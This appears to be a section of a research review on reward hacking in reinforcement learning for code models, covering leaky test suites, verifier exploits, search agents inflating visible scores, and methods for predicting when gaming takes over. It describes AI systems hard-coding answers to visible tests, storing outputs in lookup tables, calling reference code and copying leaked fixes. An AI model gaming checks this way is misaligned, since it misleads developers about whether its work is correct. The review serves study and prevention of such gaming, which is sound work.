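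These replies make a reasonable case that such loopholes can occur and that models can learn to use them without being told to. They don't establish that gaming would spread as fast through a more varied set of tasks, and *Investigating reward hacking* gives a reason to doubt it. For that study, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier and trained mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on them. Across many training setups, the models learned to game very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes.

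EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily carry gaming over from one problem to another. In a separate experiment, it fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still used about 25%, while Qwen3-32B used fewer than 5%.

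But Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B ended up gaming most of the time in Wu and Tang's experiments, so the model family can't be the whole explanation. The variety of loopholes probably also matters. If 26 kinds of loophole are spread evenly over the problems, a trick that works on only one kind earns reward on about 4% of the problems. In the other experiments, every problem had the same weakness, so one trick could earn reward on all of them.

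Some gaming remained in EleutherAI's runs. In one example, the gap between the rewards from the flawed verifier and a secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Many of the answers behind that gap were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed verifier's tests missed.

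## When tests are merely incomplete, does gaming grow with training?

Models can't rewrite most test suites, but the tests usually check too few cases, so some wrong programs pass. In the most careful experiment on such gaps, about 15% of rewarded programs were wrong throughout training. But that experiment used small models and short training runs, and gaming did grow when stronger models searched for solutions against incomplete tests.

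### The same training with two sets of tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Each exercise has about three original tests, and an extension called MBPP+ adds about 105 automatically generated ones. One arm rewarded programs that passed the original tests, while the other rewarded programs that passed the extra tests, whether or not they passed the originals. The arms were otherwise identical.

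Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion parameters), with GRPO on 250 problems for 400 steps, using five random seeds per arm, eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Zhang then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the main analyses and the thresholds for judging them.

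In the arm with the original tests, the extra tests also ran on every rollout but did not affect the reward. Their results show how many rewarded programs failed the extra tests at each step.

### A flat share and an inflated reward

With Qwen, the false-positive share averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The 90% interval for the trend ran from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 2.6. The share was also flat with Llama and fell slightly with DeepSeek-Coder.

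The paper also gives a figure of 8.82%, which is a share of all rollouts, not just rewarded ones. The five Qwen runs with the original tests produced about 32,000 rollouts. Of these, 58.79% passed the original tests and earned reward, and 49.97% passed the extra tests as well. The difference, 8.82%, passed only the original tests, so this is the gaming rate if the extra tests are always right. Dividing it by 58.79% gives the 15% share of rewarded rollouts. One passage in the paper calls the 8.82% a share of rewarded rollouts, but these counts contradict that.

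The false positives made training look more successful than it was. The arm trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward than the arm trained on the extra tests (58.79% against 50.42%), but its programs were no better. On 292 problems that neither arm had trained on, graded with extra tests, the arm trained on the extra tests led by 0.20 points. The 95% upper bound on that lead was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance.

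That margin is large relative to the models' improvement. Both arms gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unseen MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. The result rules out a large loss from the weaker tests, but not a moderate one.

Training on incomplete tests might also do more harm on particular kinds of problem. On 47 unseen problems whose original tests were known to have gaps, the Qwen arm trained on the extra tests led by 1.6 points, while the arms were level on the other 81 MBPP problems. This is weak evidence, because Zhang chose the comparison after seeing the data and five problems accounted for 60% of the difference. With DeepSeek-Coder, the difference went the other way.

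### Predicting where the false reward will fall

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from each model and ran both the original and extra tests on them. A problem's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. Over all problems, this share was 15.3% for Qwen, almost the same as during training.

The audit also predicted which problems would produce the false positives. For Qwen, the rank correlation between a problem's leakiness and its false-positive share during training was 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for problem difficulty. On the 77 training problems the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

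| Model | False-positive share over 400 steps | Rank correlation with the audit | Extra false-positive share on leaky problems | False positives that were truly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Flat | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Slight fall | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Flat | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 62.8% |

Sixteen samples are too few to find every gap. Training later produced false positives on 74 problems the audit had marked clean, though including them barely changed the estimated total. Most of the false reward came from a few problems. According to Zhang, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false reward. On some of those problems, however, the extra tests are what need repair.

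### How many of the accepted programs were really wrong?

A program can fail an extra test because the test is faulty. Zhang first checked 24 supposed false positives by hand and found that eight verdicts depended on properties of the test suites. A second check overturned six of 20 "wrong" labels given by a revised method. Zhang then classified all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs using written rules for individual problems, and a human approved each rule.

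One problem is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The expected answers came from a reference solution with a bug, so the expected answer for the input "Aaa" is 0 when the right answer is 1. A correct program fails 48 of the 102 extra tests on that problem. A test for another problem checks whether an empty expression is balanced, which the problem statement doesn't specify. On a third problem, nearly all the rejected programs were correct but too slow for the very large inputs in the extra tests.

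The estimate fell as the rules covered more of these cases. The first version left 68.84% of the false positives as truly wrong, a later one 59.91%, and the final one 47.57%, or 1,342 programs. Each new rule could only remove programs from the truly wrong group, so the revisions could only lower the estimate, and another round might lower it further. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the false positives cluster on certain problems. Llama's higher figure is the least reliable of the three because its audit was the least thorough.

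Using the final figure for Qwen lowers the gaming rate from 8.8% to about 4.2% of all rollouts, and the false-positive share from 15% to about 7.1%. The trend remains flat after this correction. Zhang estimates that the share among programs confirmed as wrong could have risen by at most about one percentage point over the 400 steps in any of the three models.

### Did training teach the errors?

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones. On this account, a model writes some subtly wrong programs anyway, and the weak tests reward some of them. If the model were learning to exploit the tests, false positives should make up a growing share of the accepted programs, or converge on the kinds of errors that pass the tests most reliably.

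*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) offers a simple way to separate errors present from the start from gaming that grows with training: subtract the reward gap before optimisation from the gap afterwards. If all the errors were there from the start, the gap can be large but the difference is zero. Similarly, the false-positive share in the Qwen runs barely changed, from 15.3% before training to 15.2% in the last quarter.

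A search through the false positives of all three models also found no signs of deliberate tricks. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different from one another, so the policy had not settled on one program to repeat. It could still have learned a general habit, such as ignoring unusual inputs, that produces different code each time.

For more direct evidence, Zhang examined the untrained models' programs. On 11 problems with persistent false positives, the trained models' programs tended to give a characteristic wrong output. That output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives on nine of the 11 problems. The count ranges from seven to ten depending on how one combines the three models and treats small samples.

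Some of these outputs weren't errors. The audit of the Qwen programs cleared all or nearly all of them on three of the 11 problems. The argument still holds without those three, because the untrained models matched or exceeded the trained ones on seven of the remaining eight.

Training can still reinforce wrong programs when their share of accepted programs stays flat, as in the replicator model described earlier. If a verifier's acceptance rate rose from 55% to 65% while that share stayed at 15%, the gaming rate would rise from about 8.3% to 9.8%.

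Zhang's runs offered plenty of opportunity for this. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests. These groups did not become more common during training. Zhang also checked whether training had made false positives more probable relative to correct programs, but too slightly to show up in behaviour. After matching programs for length, Zhang found no detectable difference in DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, the two models with saved final versions.

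There is good evidence that training did not favour false positives over correct programs, but weaker evidence that it did not reinforce false positives at all.

### Why these errors might not spread

Gupta and Joshi classify the errors in Zhang's result as ones that a policy cannot exploit. That doesn't quite fit their definition, because the models produced false positives often enough for training to reinforce them. Something other than rarity must have kept the false positives from becoming more common.

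The most likely reason is that the bugs had little in common. Unlike a habit of overwriting tests, a mistake about capital letters earns reward on only one problem. The variety of wrong programs would also slow growth within a single problem, as in the softmax model described earlier.

The design also gave the models few attempts at each problem. The paper's counts imply 16 rollouts per step, split between two problems, so each of the 250 problems came up only about three times in 400 steps, for a total of about 26 attempts. Each problem also came up about three times in the first LeetCode experiment by Wong and colleagues, and gaming still took over, but there the model could practise the same trick on all 992 problems. A model would probably need to see each problem many more times to learn a separate exploit for it.

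Zhang tested the effect of run length with new 800-step runs of DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, using three seeds per arm. The preregistered test for growth mainly used the share of groups in which every accepted program was a false positive. That share fell by about 0.01 points per 100 steps in both models. The proportion of rollouts that passed both sets of tests rose by about 6 points over the run in DeepSeek-Coder and 10 in Llama, so the models were still learning.

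The DeepSeek-Coder result is stronger than the Llama result. The DeepSeek-Coder runs had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the whole run. For Llama, a rise would have had to be about 8 points to have the same chance of being detected, and a 4-point rise would have been missed about 63% of the time. By one estimate, Llama's false positives did increase as a share of all rollouts, by about 1.2 points over the 800 steps, mostly early on and alongside a larger increase in correct programs. A second estimate was consistent with no increase.

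No 800-step runs used Qwen, even though Qwen models learned to tamper most readily in Countdown-Code. Even the longer runs reused the same 250 short problems and involved only about 12,800 rollouts each, a quarter of the number in a 200-step LeetCode run. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks.

Gaming can also grow during training when the checks are fixed and one shortcut works on many tasks. Deng and colleagues saw hard-coding to the visible tests become dominant in some runs, and Gupta and Joshi cite logic tasks on which the gap between verifier reward and true reward widened.

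### When models search against incomplete tests

A model can optimise against tests without any change to its weights. For example, a coding agent can write a program, run the tests, revise the program and keep the version that scores best. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, measured what happens as this search continues. The full study also appears in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on a larger benchmark.

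The main experiment used 43 tasks from KernelBench, in which an agent has to write faster versions of GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents could see how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete model and measured whether that model trained faster. They counted a task as reward hacking if the kernel was faster by itself but the complete model either didn't train faster or failed to run.

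Three models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, each searched for 100 steps, with three trials per task. The gap between success on the visible measure and on the real one widened from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that most of the real improvements came in the early steps and that later steps increasingly selected kernels that only looked better.

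This definition is broader than the one this report uses for gaming. A kernel can be correct and truly faster, yet make no measurable difference to a large model that spends little time running it. The growth also partly reflects how the search works. The agent keeps its best visible score, so the share of tasks with an apparent improvement can't fall, and the gap widens whenever the share with a real improvement doesn't rise as much.

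The 57.8% is a difference between two success rates, so it is not directly comparable with the study's overall rate for kernel tasks, 73.8%. On ten algorithm problems, such as scheduling and packing, the agents could see only some of the test cases, and 46.8% of searches improved the visible score without improving the score on the full set. This setup is closer to Zhang's incomplete tests, but the paper doesn't report a trend over steps for it.

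Asking the agents to review their own search for signs of gaming had inconsistent effects. A review after each apparent improvement lowered the gaming rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the algorithm problems. On the kernel tasks, reviews at random steps helped at only one of the three frequencies tried.

Search preserves a successful exploit because the agent uses high-scoring code as the starting point for its next revision. In RLVR, every rollout starts from scratch, and a successful exploit only makes the policy slightly more likely to write something similar. The search agent also spends all 100 steps on one task, whereas Zhang's models spread 400 steps over 250 problems.

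*SpecBench* provides an example of this selection. In the benchmark, agents build 30 large programs, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combine them. In one search for a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it wrote a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs and returned stored results. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because of its higher visible score.

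Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but failed together, such as a database that could join tables and group rows but not do both in one query. The typical gap between visible and hidden scores persisted with more search. For Codex and Claude Code, it grew late in the search, though the curve was flatter for one strategy, which refined a single program and kept the best version so far. No weights changed in any of these experiments, so the widening gaps came from repeated selection by score.

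Selecting agents by score doesn't always make gaming more common on other tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the software around an agent and chose new versions by their grades. On kernel tasks outside the benchmark used for selection, gaming declined over successive chosen versions. The design kept the score an agent worked towards separate from the grade used to choose between agents, which may have helped. The experiment doesn't show which rewrites changed the behaviour.

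### Training on kernels and software repositories

Reinforcement learning on longer programming tasks would be the best test of whether Zhang's result extends beyond short exercises. But few of these training runs have a published gaming rate for each training step, and in several the main loophole was a leaked solution rather than incomplete tests.

*The Verification Horizon* comes closest to answering this question, with training curves for an internal version of Qwen-Turbo trained to repair real software. A monitor flagged suspicious behaviour, mostly attempts to find the published fix. In a run that did not penalise this behaviour, the proportion of tasks solved without it fell sharply late in training, even while the tests still accepted many patches. In the final evaluation, averaged over three benchmarks, 28.6% of attempts passed with flagged behaviour and 40.2% passed without it,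 so about 42% of all passes involved flagged behaviour.

The late fall is evidence that training can amplify a shortcut on realistic tasks. But a copied fix is usually correct code, and looking up fixes is a skill that carries over between repositories, unlike most of the bugs in Zhang's experiment.

In the same paper's analysis of Qwen-Turbo's attempts at training tasks, 30% showed signs of overfitting to visible tests, and 51.6% of those passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. Attempts that retrieved parts of a solution made up only 4.3% of the total, but 72.3% of them passed. If these behaviours caused the differences in pass rate, training would reinforce retrieval and discourage overfitting. But overfitting attempts could have passed less often because the model was more likely to overfit on harder problems.

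*Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early run in which agents copied exposed reference code in 12.33% of attempts on one group of tasks. Those attempts made up 42.84% of the ones that earned reward. The paper gives a single copying rate for the run, so it doesn't show whether copying was growing. The developers then removed the leaks.

*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined AutoTriton, an earlier model trained to write GPU kernels, which earned no reward for code without the marker of a custom kernel. About 10% of its answers on one set of tasks still gamed the check, for example by including a kernel that the program never called. Liu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an added check that a custom kernel actually runs. The proportion of correct kernels at least as fast as the original kept rising, but the proportion at least 20% faster levelled off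 after about 100 steps. The model had learned to make trivial changes that met the weaker standard. This shows a model moving towards the easiest solutions that earn reward, though it isn't gaming in the strict sense because the kernels were correct.

*Kevin* (2025), another project on GPU kernels, reports that in early experiments a 7-billion-parameter model often gamed the checker by copying or calling the reference code it was supposed to replace. Like Wu and Tang, its developers attribute the gaming to a shortage of correct answers. They switched to a 32-billion-parameter model and made the format checks stricter. By comparison, Zhang's models solved about half or somewhat over a third of their problems during training, so most of the reward went to correct programs.

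The nearest equivalent to Zhang's experiment on real software is a control run in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). The researchers trained two models on SWE-smith, a set of repair tasks that they had not deliberately made easy to game, though Rajan's audit had found that its tests accepted some wrong patches. They then measured gaming on problems whose tests contradict the task. On software repairs of this kind, both models gamed the tests less often than before training. On programming-contest problems, one model stayed at 0.5% and the other rose to 6.4%. After training that rewarded gaming, the rates on the contest problems were 52% and 13%. On a separate test of reward hacking, ordinary training raised the first model's rate from 23% to 30%. These before-and-after measurements suggest that ordinary coding tasks encourage gaming much less than tasks that reward it, but they don't show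 how many wrong patches earned reward during training.

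## What decides the step at which gaming takes over, and can it be predicted?

In the LeetCode experiments described earlier, gaming took over at very different steps in different models, and in some runs it never did. The step depends on how often the model already games its verifier before training, the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, the difficulty of the tasks, the order in which the model is given them, and the number of attempts it makes at each one. Researchers can now predict the typical takeover step to within 20% for a loophole they already know about, but they have not shown that they can do this for one nobody has noticed.

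### How much does the starting rate matter?

The simplest test is in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect. The company asked the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded stories that contained a particular word. Each run rewarded a different word and lasted 100 steps, with a batch size of 128.

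| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it | Steps expected from steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 | 28 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the log-odds of using the word rose by 0.227 at every step, a rate that fits "midnight" and "forgotten". The three rarest words took much longer than this rate implies. The wait for them to first appear explains only a little of the delay, since even "Tuesday" should have appeared about once every five steps. The rare words must also have spread slowly after the model first used them. The GRPO equations described earlier predict this, because in them an output spreads faster as it becomes more common.

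Prime Intellect concludes that the starting rate matters less below about 1%, but the table doesn't support this. "Tuesday" started at half the rate of "copper" and took more than twice as long. The lowest rates are also very uncertain. All six percentages match counts out of 640 stories, which would mean "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.004% to 0.87%.

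The company's other conclusion, that rarity delayed the words but did not stop them, is better supported, since "Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories by step 100.

In further runs, the model wrote short texts that had to follow rules, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas, and a hidden reward was given for the word "silver". When the visible reward required meeting every rule, which the model almost never did, "silver" took 38 steps to appear in half of the texts. With only the easiest rule, which the model always met, it took 47 steps. With seven rules and partial credit, which let the model keep improving, it took 77. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the two rewards compete, and when the visible reward can't rise further, the hidden word is the main thing that still distinguishes one rollout from another.

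A ban on the letter "v" even made the model use "silver" more. Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so the ban limited how much the model could gain from the visible task. Developers who try to block a known trick by making the task harder may therefore encourage it.

The finding about very easy tasks probably doesn't carry over to ordinary verifiers. "Silver" always added to the reward, even when the text met every rule, whereas a program that games its tests usually gets the same reward as a correct one. If every rollout in a group passes, gaming therefore has no advantage. The finding about very hard tasks should carry over, because a gaming rollout may be the only one that gets any reward on those tasks.

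### Evidence from 325 training runs

Deng and colleagues, who had far more data, doubted that the starting rate could predict the takeover. Their SimHack dataset covers 325 GRPO runs on medium and hard LeetCode problems, with about 75,000 training steps and 19.3 million rollouts in total. The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters. In 305 runs, the policy could supply the code that tested its answer. In the other 20, it could pass by satisfying only the examples printed in the problem.

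Onset here is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. For the 305 runs, hacks include the failed attempts and needless tampering described earlier, as well as wrong answers that passed. This broader count can make the onset in those runs earlier, but never later.

For the printed examples, they count a program as a hack only if it passes every example and fails every other test. A partly correct program that passes the examples but fails on unusual inputs earns full reward and is also a false positive, but they classify it as "other". The gaming rate as defined earlier would include such programs, so it would be higher and could reach half sooner.

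Deng and colleagues compared starting policies and found that one that hacked more often before training could take substantially longer to reach the onset of hacking. A policy that rarely hacked at first could discover the loophole and quickly come to exploit it more often. Onset also came at a different step when they kept the starting policy the same and varied the rest of the training setup.

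Raising the number of rollouts per task from 16 to 32 or 64 could make gaming take over at an earlier step. Deng and colleagues explain that a larger group of rollouts is more likely to include a rare hack, which training can then reinforce. If a model hacks 0.09% of the time, the chance that a group includes a hack is about 1.4% with 16 rollouts and about 5.6% with 64. But each step still covered 16 tasks, so using 64 rollouts per task quadrupled the rollouts per step, and gaming could take over after fewer steps but more total rollouts.

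Task order also mattered. Starting with easy tasks and moving to harder ones, as many developers do, led to an earlier onset of gaming than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard tasks for later, when the policy may already have found the loophole and correct answers are too rare to compete with it. The runs in which Wu and Tang capped the number of correct answers also fit this explanation.

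A lower learning rate probably delayed onset beyond the end of training. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the usual 7 × 10⁻⁵, the median onset was identical in every group of runs that Deng and colleagues compared. The researchers recorded the last step as the onset for any run that never reached the threshold. The medians would be unlikely to match unless nearly all of these runs were recorded that way.

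Even runs with the same settings differed widely in when gaming took over. Deng and colleagues repeatedly split ten runs of each setup into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets. The two medians differed by 23.5% on average across eight setups, and by 44.5% for the setup that placed the most hack-prone tasks last. A developer who trains once with each of two task orders could therefore easily pick the worse one.

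### Frequency, acceptance and difficulty

A model can attempt a trick often without earning much from it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply how often a policy produces a trick by how often the verifier accepts it:

exposure = rollouts per step × chance of producing the trick × chance of acceptance

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded uses of the trick per step at the start of training. With 256 rollouts per step, a trick that appears in 2% of rollouts and passes the checker 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1.

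Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems. The verifiers were language models, some of which accept responses that contain no answer, such as a stock opening phrase. The researchers selected 14 such patterns. The Qwen2.5 model almost never produced them on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first fine-tuned it to produce each one at a chosen rate.

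They then ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps. In 12 runs, at least one pattern took off, which they defined as a rise of at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. The pattern with the highest exposure took off first in all 12 of these runs. The pattern the verifier accepted most often took off first in six, and the pattern the policy produced most often did so in only two.

The number of steps before a pattern took off was also roughly inversely proportional to its exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. In six further runs with only two patterns each, the researchers recorded their predictions before training. They named the right pattern every time, and it took off in the first half of the range of steps they had predicted.

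Whether a gaming pattern spread rapidly depended on problem difficulty. With these fine-tuned policies, one did in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. Most responses in a group failed on hard problems, so GRPO gave each trick the checker accepted about 2.6 times the advantage it gave on easy problems.

These results help reconcile the other two studies. Prime Intellect rewarded its chosen word every time and kept the task and model the same in the forest runs, so only the starting rate varied. Deng and colleagues counted failed attempts, which earn little or nothing, so a policy with a high starting rate could still have low exposure. They didn't test this explanation, and it can't account for the differences between runs that started from the same policy.

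The exposure needed for a takeover varies greatly between experiments. In the 36 main runs by Lyu and colleagues, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off within 300 steps. "Copper" started with an exposure of about 0.4 and was in half the stories by step 45. In the first LeetCode experiment by Wong and colleagues, gaming took over in 80 to 100 steps even though exposure was at most 0.23. Learning rates probably explain part of this variation, since Lyu and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ and Prime Intellect used 10⁻⁴. An exposure level that was safe in one setup therefore can't be assumed to be safe in another.

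Exposure also doesn't predict which trick will eventually dominate. In three of the six runs with two tricks, the second trick started with an exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46 but later overtook the early winner because the verifier accepted it more often. Once a trick fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that trick's acceptance rate, so only responses that pass more often can still become more common.

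A model can also be ready to game even when its starting rate of gaming is low, as was the case for two of the models that Khalifa and colleagues had primed with a few gaming examples.

### Why rare hard-coding beat common mistakes

In the 20 runs with printed examples, the policy could earn reward with wrong code either by writing a mistaken program that happened to pass the examples or by hard-coding their answers. Among programs that passed only the examples before training, mistaken ones were relatively common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

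Deng and colleagues attribute this to how strongly each behaviour spreads between tasks. Every problem in this set printed its examples, so a policy that learned to store their answers on one problem could do the same on others, but a mistaken method for counting grid colourings is of little use in a problem about text. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for Zhang's flat share of false positives.

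A much smaller experiment supports this explanation. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted one wrong answer per problem. Wrong answers initially made up about 13% of accepted answers. That share fell to 2.5% when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, but ended at about 16% when it accepted the same one for all 64.

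The evidence from the LeetCode runs is less direct. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to their runs and used it to rank the problems by how much gaming on each one encouraged gaming elsewhere. They print one program for each of the top three problems and describe all three programs as shortcuts or hard-coding. Only one plainly stores answers. Another returns its input almost unchanged, and the third just reverses some text, so those two could be honest attempts that were too simple.

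The simulator also places ordinary mistakes in the "other" category, which has no direct influence on other tasks in the model, so it could not have shown that mistakes spread less than hard-coding. The prompts may also have contributed. They asked for "the most minimalist" code and said that it should pass the examples shown, and storing the answers is one way to follow that request.

Some models seem to carry gaming from task to task much less readily. In EleutherAI's experiments, larger Qwen3 models barely learned to game 26 kinds of verifier, even though every problem description contained a hint that made the loophole fairly easy to notice. The hints were disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. Changing the mix of loopholes or letting the models revise a first attempt did little to increase gaming. Fine-tuning on 371 examples mostly made the models more reliable at exploits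 they could already find when asked. Knowing how to game a verifier is therefore different from doing so without being asked, and a measure of one can be a poor guide to the other.

### Simulating a run before training

Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks only the probabilities of three outcomes for each task: a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It doesn't generate any code or text. It uses a few completed runs to learn how these probabilities change, and then predicts what would happen under a different training setup.

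The starting probabilities come from the untrained policy. For the main loophole, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about a million in total. They needed to take this sample only once for each starting policy, and it gave a far more precise starting rate than the 640 stories that the keyword results seem to be based on.

The simulator stores each probability as the log of its ratio to the probability of "other". Suppose a task starts at 5% correct, 1% hacking and 94% other. If training adds 1 to this value for correct answers and 4 for hacking, the probabilities become about 8% correct, 34% hacking and 58% other.

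At each simulated step, the program selects the tasks that the planned run would use and draws the planned number of outcomes for each task from that task's current probabilities. A group of 16 outcomes might contain one correct answer, no hacks and 15 other outcomes. Because the draws are random, a rare hack may appear early in one simulation and late in another.

The program then gives each outcome a reward and compares it with the others on the same task, as GRPO does. These relative rewards determine how every log-ratio changes. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over several steps, the rule is

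Δ(new) = Δ + η(AΔ + b)

Here Δ is how far a log-ratio has moved since training began, and η changes with the learning rate. The coefficient A strengthens or weakens an existing change, and b adds a new one. The program calculates both from the whole batch of outcomes, so a successful hack on one task can make hacking more likely on a task that wasn't in the batch.

Deng and colleagues give each combination of task and behaviour two short lists of numbers, one for the influence it exerts and one for the influence it receives. To get the effect of one combination on another, the program multiplies each entry in the first one's exerted list by the matching entry in the second one's received list and adds up the results. Storing a separate effect for every pair would take almost four million numbers for each coefficient, because there are 992 tasks and two behaviours. The researchers chose the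 list entries that made the outcomes in the completed runs most probable.

Repeating the steps for the length of the planned run simulates one history. A hundred such simulations give a typical onset step and a range.

### How accurate were the predictions?

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same settings and task order. They used it to predict the onset of gaming for the 4-billion-parameter model in eight setups, some of which also changed the task order, the learning rate or the number of rollouts. They compared these predictions with the median onset in five real runs. As a baseline, they compared the median of five other real runs with that same median.

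| Setup for the larger model | Error of the simulator | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, version 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, version 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone tasks first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone tasks last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy tasks first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per task | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per task | 8.5% | 22.3% |
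| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The simulator also ranked the eight setups by onset more accurately than the five real runs did. Its rank correlation with the real order was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for those runs (1 would mean the same order).

A simulation could predict training better than five real runs do, because repeated runs differ too much for five to give a stable median. A hundred simulations leave little random error. Many more real runs would improve the baseline, but the simulator's systematic errors would remain.

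The lower learning rate makes both methods look slightly better than they are. If almost none of those runs reached onset, both methods only had to predict that it would not occur. Excluding that setup, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

Developers may care more about an early takeover than a typical one, because it determines how long they can train with some confidence. Deng and colleagues therefore also predicted the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached onset. Their scoring penalised predicting too late a step four times as heavily as predicting too early a step. On this measure the simulator barely beat the five real runs, with an average loss of 7.9% against 8.3%, and it did much worse in the setup with 32 rollouts per task.

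The method takes little compute once the reference runs exist. All ten reference runs together took about 133 hours of GPU time, less than three runs of the larger model. But the simulator needs runs in which gaming has already happened, labels that identify it, and the same pool of tasks as the run it predicts. It can't predict a trick that only a larger model would find.

### Choosing a safer order of tasks

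Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose the order of training tasks. They designed several orders by hand to delay gaming, simulated them and picked the four most promising. In real training, the average onset for these four was 96.6% later than for four ordinary orders (random, easy tasks first, hack-prone tasks first, and hack-prone tasks last). Before onset, models trained with the selected orders also produced correct code 4.7% more often in relative terms.

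The delay cannot all be attributed to the simulator, because the researchers had designed the selected orders to postpone gaming and did not train with the designs that the simulator had rejected. A person choosing among the designs by intuition might have done nearly as well. The rank correlation of 0.79 between simulated and real onsets across all eight orders is better evidence that the simulator itself was useful.

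The comparison also includes some weak alternatives, since putting easy tasks first tended to make onset earlier. The delay relative to random order would be more useful to a developer who already shuffles the tasks. However, any runs that never reached onset are counted as reaching it at the last step, so the true delay could be longer.

### Warning signs before gaming becomes common

Another way to predict a takeover is to test the model itself while it trains. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) did this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained the model with GRPO on 3,200 programming-contest problems, using an incomplete set of tests. The model could also defeat these tests by three kinds of tampering. They use the name PRIME for a model's learned ability to judge whether a program is correct, predict whether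 the tests will accept it, and work out how to exploit any difference.

At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed these tests without solving the task. They asked the model whether each program was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three answers got at least 4.

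The score crossed 35% near step 124. Sustained gaming, which Beigi and colleagues define as gaming in at least 25% of rollouts at two consecutive evaluations, began near step 164. The 40-step gap depends partly on these two thresholds, which the researchers chose to describe the curves. But each is about a third of the way up its curve's rise, so their choice of thresholds probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

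The definition of gaming matters more. Beigi and colleagues count a program as a hack only if it passes at least 80% of the training tests and less than 10% of a complete set. Programs that passed the training tests but only part of the complete set became common earlier than these hacks did. The model's results on the complete tests peaked near step 100 and then fell from 49% to 12%. Anyone running the complete tests at regular intervals would have seen the decline around the time the PRIME score was rising, and perhaps before it crossed its threshold.

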